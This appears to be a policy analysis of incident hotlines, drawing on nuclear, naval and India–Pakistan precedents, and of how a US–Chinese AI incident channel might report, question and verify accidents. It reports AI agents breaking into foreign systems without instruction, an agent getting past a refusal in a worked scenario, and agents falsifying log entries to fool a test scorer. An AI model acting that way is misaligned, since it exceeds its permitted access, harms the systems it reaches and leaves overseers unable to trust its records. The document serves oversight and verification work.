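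Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations. Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage American forces to operate near China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. Finally, Chinese officials below the top have little authority to speak to foreigners and risk accusations of foreign influence if they do, so nobody wants to answer until the leadership has agreed on a response, which may take days.

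These explanations have different implications for an AI accident. If Beijing mainly objects to protecting American patrols, it might well accept a call about a company's runaway agent, since taking that call would not legitimise anything. If the obstacle is that no official may speak without orders, the subject of the call makes no difference. Freeman and McFarland do not try to establish which explanation is right, and their list of incidents is not enough to settle it. An American official should therefore be prepared for several days of silence and should not infer anything in particular from it.

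The same list contains one clear success. In autumn 2020, some Chinese officials feared that Donald Trump might start a crisis with China before the election. Retired officers and academics in unofficial talks told the Pentagon about these fears, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China wanted information that Milley could supply, whereas in 2023 Washington was asking for the conversation and Beijing had little to gain from it.

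The example has come up again in the debate about AI. In September 2026, scholars proposed a US–Chinese military hotline for AI incidents, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported Freeman's doubts alongside the proposal.

### Agreements made for accidents

Three older agreements go further than the cyber measures by requiring states to give notice of particular events. The first two are between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the third is open to all states.

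| Agreement | What triggers notice | Who sends it, and how | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident measures agreement, 1971 | A possible nuclear detonation that is accidental, unauthorised or unexplained; unidentified objects on missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if there is a risk of nuclear war; some planned missile launches | Either government, immediately for incidents and in advance for launches; urgent messages go mainly by hotline | No list |
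| Incidents-at-sea agreement, 1972 | A collision, damage or another incident between the two sides' ships or aircraft; planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft | The navies, through naval attachés; for planned dangers, radio warnings usually three to five days ahead | "Appropriate information" about incidents |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | An accident that releases, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Time, place, nature, facility, likely cause, details of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps |

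The 1971 agreement requires the United States and Russia to notify each other if their missile-warning systems show signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war, even if they suspect the other side of causing it. An uncontrolled AI agent in a warning satellite's network could plausibly trigger this duty. The notification gives a government under suspicion a chance to explain itself before the other side acts. China is not a party, and no similar agreement binds Washington and Beijing.

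Events that dangerous are rare, so it is hard to say how well the duty works. In October 1986 an explosion crippled the Soviet submarine K-219, which was carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. The Soviet Union told Washington the next day and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. This was consistent with the 1971 agreement, whether or not officials had it in mind.

The incidents-at-sea agreement deals with a much more ordinary danger. Warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and their crews sometimes misjudged the distance or tried to frighten the other side. Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. The two sides must also meet every year to review what went wrong. The officers at these meetings understood each other's work and could discuss a near-collision without reopening every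 argument between their governments.

Most histories credit the agreement with making serious incidents less common, and the meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. The agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement covered the high seas, and the two governments disagreed about where the Americans had a right to sail.

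The 1986 convention followed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April of that year. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Under the convention, the source state must notify others "forthwith", keep its information up to date and answer requests for more. Each party must name a contact point that is available continuously.

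Of the three, this convention is the closest model for reporting a company's AI accident. It applies to facilities run by private firms, so a government cannot use private ownership as an excuse for not reporting an accident. Under the convention, states report an "assumed or established" cause, so they can send a first notice before finishing their investigation.

But the convention has no means of forcing a state to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state reported an accident that could explain it. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant is, but Russia denied that Mayak was responsible. Other countries could trace the cloud using their own measurements and wind data, but a ministry with an AI agent in its network has no equivalent evidence of where the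 agent came from.

### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they had fought an air battle three years before. The missile, which carried no live warhead, flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistani territory in less than four minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody.

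India could have explained within minutes, because the two armies' directors of military operations have a hotline and India must have known very quickly that one of its missiles was missing. But Pakistan had received no explanation when its military announced the crash on 10 March. India admitted to an accidental firing on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and calling the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which India did not accept. In August India dismissed three air force officers after finding that they had not followed procedures.

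Two agreements between the countries nearly covered the incident. A 2005 agreement requires advance notice of ballistic missile tests, but this was a cruise missile and nobody had planned a test. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons that could cause fallout or start a nuclear war, but an official could argue that an unarmed missile did not qualify. A duty to report any weapon that crosses the border by mistake would have applied more clearly.

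Pakistan did not retaliate, though one press report, citing unnamed people, claimed that it had prepared a similar missile and held back because something seemed amiss. Its radar operators had tracked a single missile from inside India to a field in Punjab. No second missile came, and there was no crisis at the time, so Pakistan could wait at little risk. These circumstances explain the peaceful outcome better than any measure the two countries had agreed, because those measures had produced no communication for two days.

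### Why an AI agent is harder to report

The cases are few, but some have features in common. Governments answered when the message was about something they already feared, as China did in 2020. Lines in routine use were better prepared for an emergency, as the risk reduction centres were in 2016. The naval agreement covered a narrow subject and brought the same kind of specialists together every year. Channels worked less well when a call would have given the caller an advantage, or when nobody had permission to answer. They worked badly in 2022 even though India had a clear interest in explaining itself, perhaps because the officers involved feared blame or wanted more information first.

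Most of these features could carry over to AI incidents, because a narrow subject, a precise trigger, regular communication and yearly meetings do not depend on the kind of machine that went wrong. The difficulty is identifying the source. Pakistan could see where the missile had come from, and India knew the missile was its own. The victim of an AI agent may not know which government to call, and the government it calls may not know that one of its companies is involved.

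The crew that fires a missile also knows at once if it is lost, and the flight is over in minutes. An AI agent's operator can remain unaware for weeks, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. A duty to notify "immediately" therefore has a clear meaning for a missile but not for an agent.

This matters because a reliable habit of giving notice changes the meaning of silence. Suppose that a victim thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, that an attacker never sends a notice, and that a share n of accidents leads to a notice within a week. After a week with no notice, the probability of an accident is

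(1 − n) / (2 − n).

Silence lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.47 if n is 0.1, and to 0.09 if n is 0.9. The larger drop is reasonable for missiles, because an honest government has had plenty of time to call. It can be badly wrong for AI agents, because the operator may not yet know there is anything to report. If Canberra and Washington had already been used to prompt notices, and Australia had itself noticed the intruder in the Medicare portal, a week without a notice would have looked like proof of an attack.

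## What would an AI incident channel between two governments need?

An AI incident channel is a standing line between named offices of two governments for reporting and asking about AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create one. So far the channel exists only as one sentence in each government's summit statement, and neither government has said publicly who will answer or what the two sides will report.

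### The US–Chinese channel on paper

American and Chinese officials had already discussed an emergency line for AI in 2023, before the summit, and they met in Switzerland the next year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing naturally sees American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in a channel revived in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

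On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed trade and AI in New York with a team led by China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The leaders met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

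| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The differences between the two governments' accounts are small. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Beijing's text kept the usual term. That is harmless as long as "super intelligence" means AI. If American officials later took it to mean only the most capable models, Beijing would count a break-in by an agent running on a smaller model as an incident, but Washington would not. It matters more that the White House had not explained what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China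 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the Chinese text came out, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether Beijing had adopted the narrower American approach. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, though China would keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. A line for reporting accidents is one of the few measures compatible with both positions.

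In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the two countries were still setting up the channel. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, which worked from the official text of the speech, wrote that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That description covers warnings from the source state but leaves out questions from a victim that has found an intruder.

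Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

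No public report confirms that the November dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, with He and Bessent in charge, but no other outlet is known to have given that date. Neither government has announced that the channel is open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

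The channel seems to belong with the two countries' trade consultations for now, judging by the names of the two leaders. China's Commerce Ministry counts the September talks as the first AI dialogue and places them under those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage is that the trade teams had already met for eight rounds and know each other. But the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A trade dispute that stopped the consultations could also stop work on the channel.

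The armed forces have separate arrangements. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Nobody has said publicly which channel would be used to report that a company's agent had strayed into a military network.

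### Supporters and doubters

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls a hotline "a step in the right direction". He worries about agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, because he does not see how either government would currently assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, scholars from a Washington think tank and a Beijing university have made proposals that focus on military danger, including a military hotline for AI incidents. A civilian office might be too slow if automated defences on both sides retaliated against each other, as in Tianjiao Jiang's scenario. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, another contributor, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA, the American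 state broadcaster, that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreement. He expects competition to complicate any cooperation, because China is close enough behind to think it can catch up. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

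McGuire may well be right about treaties, but a working channel needs fewer concessions than a treaty would. Washington and Beijing don't need each other's consent to put staff on duty at night, rehearse with them, and require their own companies to report incidents. They have to negotiate only what they will report to each other, how fast, and what each may do with the information it receives.

### What counts as an incident?

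Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's, because it involved unauthorised access without harm that serious.

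A good test for which intrusions to report through the channel is whether a victim who didn't know the cause could reasonably take the intrusion for the work of a state. For preventing misattribution, this works better than harm, the natural threshold for a law on compensation, because a harmless intrusion can be alarming. An agent that reads a few files at a company maintaining missile-warning satellites does almost no damage, but the victim might suspect preparation for war. An agent that crashes an online shop for a day costs the shop money, but no foreign ministry is likely to think that a government ordered it.

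Triolo's broader trigger might seem likely to flood the channel. At present it would not. Between July and October 2026, AI companies disclosed about 15 episodes that reached an outside party. If all of them had hit systems in China, the channel would have carried about one warning a week. The number will probably grow as companies run more agents, so it would be sensible to sort incidents by urgency from the start. A workable scale might look like this:

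| What the agent reached or did | First message after discovery | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command, missile warning, or anything that endangers lives | Within an hour | National leaders and the military line |
| A government, military or critical infrastructure system; any serious disruption; any agent that is still running | Within 24 hours | Duty desks |
| Other systems, with no lasting effect | In a monthly list | Duty desks |

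The definition should also depend on what happened rather than why. The American agencies' term "SI control incident" covers only uninstructed actions, so it leaves out hijacked agents. If the United States used it for the channel, officials would have to rule out a hijacker before deciding whether they had anything to report, which could take weeks. A rule covering any agent that enters the other country's systems without permission would let them report the incident first and add the cause later.

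Read literally, such a rule would also cover espionage, and neither government will report its own spies. The agreement could exempt intelligence operations explicitly, or the two sides could leave them out of the text and rely on a tacit understanding. An explicit exemption seems more honest, although diplomats may find it embarrassing to write down. Either way, both governments should promise never to send a false notice. Each expects the other to stay silent about its intelligence operations, but one invented accident would cast doubt on every later message.

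### What companies have to tell their own governments

A government cannot share information that its companies have withheld from it. Triolo therefore expects that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules were mostly written for other purposes.

| Rules | Who must report | Main trigger | Deadline | Would they have covered the Medicare breach? |
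|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (2022) | Operators of American critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident affecting them | 72 hours, once the detailed rules are in force | No, the duty falls on victims |
| California: Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
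| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Probably not |
| EU: AI Act, with its voluntary code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Doubtful, because the harm was small |
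| China: national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (2025) | Network operators in China | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Unclear for harm done abroad |

The shortest reporting deadlines apply mainly to organisations that have suffered an incident. Under China's one-hour rule, the Chinese government could learn very quickly of an intruder in a Chinese power company, but it is much less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report that its own agent had broken into an American company. American federal law has a similar gap, and the incident practices that the US government published in October are voluntary.

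California's law comes closest to requiring the source of an incident to report it, but its definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A quiet break-in at a foreign statistics portal meets neither condition. Companies send their reports to California's emergency services office, which may, but need not, pass them to the federal government. A federal official could therefore truthfully tell Beijing that he knew of no incident even though California had received a report of one.

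For a channel to work, companies would have to report every unauthorised entry by their AI agents into a foreign system, however small the damage, directly to the office that runs the channel. The first report should be short and due within a day or so. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, already requires reports in stages. An organisation that suffers a significant incident sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. A company that knows only that its agent entered a system without authorisation could send an early warning on time without guessing at the cause.

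Companies will also report sooner if a prompt report earns them some protection from penalties, as Australia plans.

### Why the channel must carry questions

All these deadlines begin when the company discovers the incident, so none of them would have shortened the 53 days before OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach. If the government that received the report had passed it on at once, Australia would have heard after 68 days with a 15-day deadline, or 56 days with a 72-hour deadline, instead of 83.

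The source state may therefore be the last to learn of an incident. A channel built for the alerts Bessent described would have carried no messages during those 53 days, even with both governments using it correctly. Only the victim could have shortened the delay, by noticing the intruder and asking about it. A question gives the provider a time and an address to search for, instead of leaving it to find one break-in among billions of past runs.

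It is hard to decide how much detail to include in the question, because more detail would make the agent session easier to find but would also tell the other government more about the victim. A provider that starts 10 million agent sessions a day starts about 69,000 in an average ten-minute window. If its records show which addresses its agents contacted, the victim's address might narrow these to one.

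Asking the other government about an intrusion reveals that the victim has noticed it. If that government's own intelligence service was responsible, the service knows to change its tools and perhaps to destroy evidence. It also learns roughly how long detection took. If the victim names three compromised servers and the intruder was in five, the intruder knows that the other two are still safe to use.

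The victim can reduce the risk that its question helps the intruder. Before asking, it can save its logs and block the known ways in. It can give the public address through which the intruder entered, which the intruder already knows, and leave out the internal systems and the method of detection. If governments exchange routine questions often, a single question also stands out less. But a victim that waits to ask until it has found every trace may let the agent run for another week, and if the intrusion was an accident, the secrecy had no benefit.

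A government could also use the channel to spy, by asking about invented incidents to learn how quickly the other side's companies can search their records and how long they keep them. The answering desk should therefore report only whether it found a match for the address and time, and it should be able to refuse further questions after a long run without a match.

### Staff, secrecy and rehearsals

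Bessent and He can open a dialogue, but other people will have to read the server logs, at any hour. Triolo expects each government to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. A single desk staffed around the clock has 168 hours a week to cover. At 40 hours each, that takes more than four people, or five or six with holidays and illness. If each shift needs both an engineer and someone fluent in the other side's language, the desk needs about a dozen people, which is a small office for either government.

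The staff will need the authority, as well as the skill, to make a provider search its records at night and to answer a foreign government without waiting for a minister's approval. Permission to answer will probably be harder to obtain in Beijing, where officials below the top have little freedom to speak to foreigners. A fixed form helps, because the leadership can approve it in advance and officials then only have to fill it in. If each field means the same in both languages, translation errors are also less likely.

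The contents of the messages have to stay protected. After the September summit, Trump said of America's lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An incident report needs very little sensitive information. The victim has to know which of its systems the agent touched and whether the agent is still running, but not how the model is designed or how the agent got out of a test.

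Sharing information about software flaws is harder. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw, the victim has to close it, but a description of the flaw could help the victim's own hackers break into other countries' systems. The source state could first name the affected product and a temporary fix, give the software's maker a short time to prepare a repair, and then send the details. The two governments should also agree not to publish each other's messages for a fixed period, because a state that expects its warning to be made public immediately will be slow to send another.

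*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Test messages like the UN directory's would be a start, but a more demanding exercise would include the companies. One government could arrange for a harmless agent to contact a decoy server in the other country. A few weeks later, the other government would send a question about the contact, and the organisers would time how long the provider takes to find the session. If it takes nine days, both governments should know that before they rely on the channel in a crisis.

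Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a more modest goal for the first meetings, which is to discuss how each country sees the risks. Reviewing recent incidents together would serve that goal and prepare the two governments for the exercises. The 2026 cases would suit this because much of what happened is already public.

### A rule for silence

One government will eventually fail to answer a question from the other. As with missing notices, silence looks more incriminating when innocent governments answer reliably. An innocent government may still miss a 24-hour deadline if its officials need permission to speak, but standing permission and regular drills would remove that excuse.

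The two governments can agree that the receiving desk will acknowledge a question within an hour and send a status report within 24 hours, even if the report is only "we have asked four companies and are still searching". An innocent state can nearly always provide that much, however little it has found out. The deadlines are needed because officials will draw conclusions from silence even if the governments agree that it means nothing.

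If a deadline passes without a reply, the caller should try a backup line and then the embassy before it assumes bad faith. A cut cable or a sleeping officer could explain one missed message. Meanwhile, the caller can keep blocking the intruder, but it should not retaliate until the backup deadlines have also passed, unless serious harm is continuing.

### A case, hour by hour

Suppose state A and state B have such a channel and have rehearsed using it. At 02:00 GMT on a Tuesday, B's security staff find an intruder on a transport ministry server. The intruder is an AI agent. A private company in A is running it, but nobody in either government knows that yet.

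| Hours after detection | In state B | In state A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm shows that an outsider has got past a refusal and copied files. Staff save the logs and start blocking the source address | Nobody is aware of a problem |
| 1 | A public registry shows that the address belongs to a cloud company in A | |
| 3 | The duty desk sends A a question | The duty desk acknowledges it within 20 minutes |
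| 4 | | The desk tells the cloud company to keep its records and identify the customer. It also asks the main AI providers to search |
| 10 | | The cloud company names the customer, a software firm testing an agent on transport research |
| 12 | Staff confirm that the traffic has stopped | The firm has halted the agent. The desk sends its first report |
| 24 | A port authority learns from A's report that the agent entered its server too, and closes the gap | The desk sends a second report, which lists the port authority's server |
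| 48 | | The desk reports that the firm had asked only for public figures, and changes the status to "accidental" |
| 72 | B asks for evidence | A offers copies of the relevant records |

The two governments could use the same form for the question at hour 3 and the first report at hour 12. The internet addresses below come from ranges reserved for examples.

| Field | B's question | A's first report |
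|---|---|---|
| Times (GMT) | Tuesday, 01:40 to 02:10 | First contact at 01:38; last at 02:10 |
| Addresses | From 203.0.113.27 to 198.51.100.8 | Same; the agent also used 203.0.113.31 |
| Systems touched | One government server open to the internet | That server; we are checking for others |
| Operator | Unknown | A private company in A |
| Agent halted? | Please halt it if you find it | Yes, at 13:30 |
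| Status | Cause unknown | Under investigation |
| Request to preserve evidence | Keep all records for the source address from Monday onwards | Keep your server logs and any files the agent left |
| Next report | Please report by 02:00 on Wednesday | Wednesday, 02:00 |

B deliberately gives few details in its message, leaving out which files the intruder copied and which alarm went off. A could start searching with only the information in the first two rows.

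A's first report gives no cause, although the firm has probably already called the incident an accident. The form allows three answers. "Accidental" means the agent acted without anyone telling it to. "Unauthorised" means someone, such as a hijacker or an employee breaking the rules, used the agent without permission. "Under investigation" is nearly always the right answer on the first day. If A wrote "accidental" at hour 12 and found a hijacker at hour 30, B would wonder what else A had got wrong. The form cannot solve the separate problem of whether B should believe the later answer.

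From the second report, B learns about the intruder at the port authority, which it had missed and could not have found by itself. A also learns that B missed the intruder. B should still welcome the information, because a hostile A would have known about the port authority from the beginning and had good reason to say nothing.

These times are optimistic. OpenAI, searching its own records, identified its agents four days after Hugging Face publicly described the attack. Here a government must first find the right company, in the middle of the night, and the customer's details must be genuine. If someone had rented the server with a stolen card and was running a downloaded model, A could report at hour 12 only that the cloud company had switched off the server, the customer's name was false, and the status was "unauthorised". B would not know who was responsible, but the intrusion would have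 stopped and B would have a copy of the server to examine.

Suppose the case gets worse, and at hour 6 the agent appears in the system that controls B's railway signals. Lives are now at risk, so the incident moves to the top of the scale, and B's leaders call A's on the political line. By then A's desk has been in touch with the cloud company for two hours. The desk still doesn't know who the customer is or whether anybody gave an order, but it can tell the company to cut off the server at once, because that requires only the server's address.

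## Could the other side check a claim of accident?

In the example above, state B asked for evidence on the third day, and state A offered copies of the software firm's records. Copies alone are weak evidence, because A could have edited them before sharing them. B can still check some of A's claim, but it first has to split the claim into separate parts.

A government that calls an intrusion an accident is usually making four claims, each of which needs its own proof: that the agent was its own, that nobody ordered the intrusion, that the intrusion has stopped, and that the government has kept nothing from it.

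### The four statements

A can show that the agent was its own by describing the intrusion in more detail than B has revealed. B did not say in its question which files the intruder copied, so if the firm's records list the same files at the same times, A almost certainly has the agent's real log.

B may also want to convince other governments. It can write down its list of files, add a long random number and send A a hash of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from any data. A can't work out the text from the hash, and B can't change the text without changing the hash. After A sends its own list, B reveals the text, and everyone can see that neither side adjusted its list to suit the other's. The exchange reveals little except how much B noticed. But a match proves only where the agent came from, not that the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence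 service that had ordered it would have the same log.

It is much harder to show that nobody gave an order. The provider's records might show that the operator's written instructions contained no order to break in, but they could not rule out that a manager phoned an engineer and asked for a task likely to lead an agent into the ministry. Sharing this evidence would also reveal the most sensitive information, including how the firm tests its agents and which software flaws the agent used.

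To show that the agent has stopped, A can halt it at a minute that B chooses, while B watches the traffic. If the agent is active on three servers, B can name a different minute for each. If traffic on each server independently had a 1 in 100 chance of stopping in any given minute anyway, three correct stops would happen by luck about once in a million tries. The test shows that A controls the agent and exposes almost nothing. It doesn't show that no second copy is running, or that A is innocent, since an attacker could also stop his own agent on time. Nobody should leave an agent in a hospital's network for the sake of a demonstration, and the test can't be used in a case like the Medicare breach, where the agent is long gone.

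A's promise that it kept none of the stolen data is nearly impossible to verify. Copying a file takes seconds, so an empty folder doesn't show that there is no copy elsewhere. Inspectors could search the firm's computers and storage logs, but they would see a great deal of unrelated material and might still miss a copy on somebody's laptop. B can check its own server for any way back in that the agent left. A can help most with the stolen data by giving B a full list of what the agent took. B can then change the passwords on the list and assume the rest has been exposed, whether or not A's promise is true.

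### Records that nobody can quietly change

A provider can make later changes to its records detectable by publishing a hash (a short fingerprint) of them before any dispute arises. The usual formula, SHA-256, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The provider could publish a single hash of its whole log, but then it would have to reveal the whole log to prove anything about it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. With only four records, it works as follows:

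1. The provider hashes each record, which gives h1, h2, h3 and h4.
2. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the pair to get h12. It does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. It joins h12 to h34, hashes them to get the root, and publishes the root.
4. Months later, to prove that record 3 is unchanged, it reveals record 3, h4 and h12.
5. The other side hashes record 3 to get h3, combines this with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the published root, record 3 is the same as it was on the day of publication.

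The other three records stay secret, because the checker sees only hashes. (If a record is short enough to guess, the provider should add a random number before hashing it.)

Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, a proof therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) points out that such trees already protect billions of the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

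Suppose OpenAI had published a root every hour in June 2026. When it wrote to Australia in September, it could have revealed the Medicare agent's instructions with a proof. Australia could then have confirmed that the instructions had existed in that form since 19 June, more than seven weeks before OpenAI says it discovered the breach. A liar would have had to prepare false instructions before knowing whether anyone would ask, and fewer liars could do that, so the proof would be stronger evidence.

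*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies the method to AI agents. Each record covers one action: what the agent proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It also lists the material the agent consulted, the versions of its software and any other agent that asked for the action. Several of these entries could help with attribution. A record of human approval would have exposed the people behind GTG-1002, and a list of consulted pages could lead an investigator to a planted instruction.

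Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, and each new root incorporates the previous root:

new root = hash(top of the new tree, previous root).

Removing a record or a whole batch breaks the chain. In tests on simulated work, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder records, or to show different histories to different people. The system added a median delay of 48 microseconds per action. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions, in batches of 100, cost $2.30, so expense is not a serious objection.

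Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that no single party can rewrite, because the parties to a dispute may never have agreed on who should keep them. Two governments with an incident channel could use a simpler method, in which each side's providers send a root to the other side's duty desk every hour. This comes to 768 bytes a day per provider. B would then hold A's roots itself and would not have to trust anyone in A to preserve them.

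### False and missing entries

An unchanged record can still be false. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of them. The cases were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the program that scored their test. A Merkle tree would have preserved the false entries unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit, since their system protects only the entries made before an intruder takes control of the recording computer.

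The tree also doesn't show that the provider recorded everything, and completeness is explicitly not a goal of the flight recorder. Numbered records can reveal a gap in one log, but not that a company ran another agent with no log at all. This is a particular problem for the claim that nobody gave an order. A single record can prove that a person approved a step, but to show that no person did, A would have to open the whole session to B, and B could still wonder about conversations elsewhere.

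A published root also does not oblige anyone to hand over the records behind it. A provider can delete them or refuse to share them. The flight recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, because its format varies between models and it raises privacy and property concerns. That may be sensible for a company's routine audits, but it deprives a foreign ministry of evidence that could help it check a claim of accident.

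### Testing the log against other evidence

The victim's log is a good check on the provider's, because the provider normally cannot edit it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. If a provider has deleted damaging entries from its log, comparing it with the victim's should reveal the gap. However, the comparison covers only activity that reached the victim's systems, and a capable intruder may have altered the victim's log too.

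A could also let B's experts watch while the firm gives the same agent the same task again. As the earlier figures showed, such reruns provide little evidence about behaviour that occurs once in many thousands of runs. The observers need to know they are watching the same model, which they can check by hashing its files and comparing the result with a hash the firm published before the incident, if it published one.

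The experts can also use a replay to test whether the log is genuine. They feed the recorded inputs into the model and see whether it would plausibly produce the recorded outputs. If somebody had replaced "get into the ministry" with "find public figures" in the log, some of the agent's next steps would probably look strange. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how far inspectors could replicate a model's work, where sensitive data could be stored in the meantime, and how to detect faked evidence. It presents more than 20 verification mechanisms and lists open research problems.

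A forger could get round a replay by giving the real model a harmless task repeatedly until it broke into something by itself. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute saw in its tests, 10 in 122, this would take about 12 attempts on average. The resulting log would be genuine, but it would list the wrong files at the wrong times, so it would match neither B's log nor a root published on the day of the intrusion. A forger would find it much harder to satisfy the replay, B's log and the published root together than any one of them alone.

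### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The nearest precedent for an outside examination is the inquiry by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI. On 29 July they agreed with the company on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had and whether they had concealed their actions. The plan was for two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

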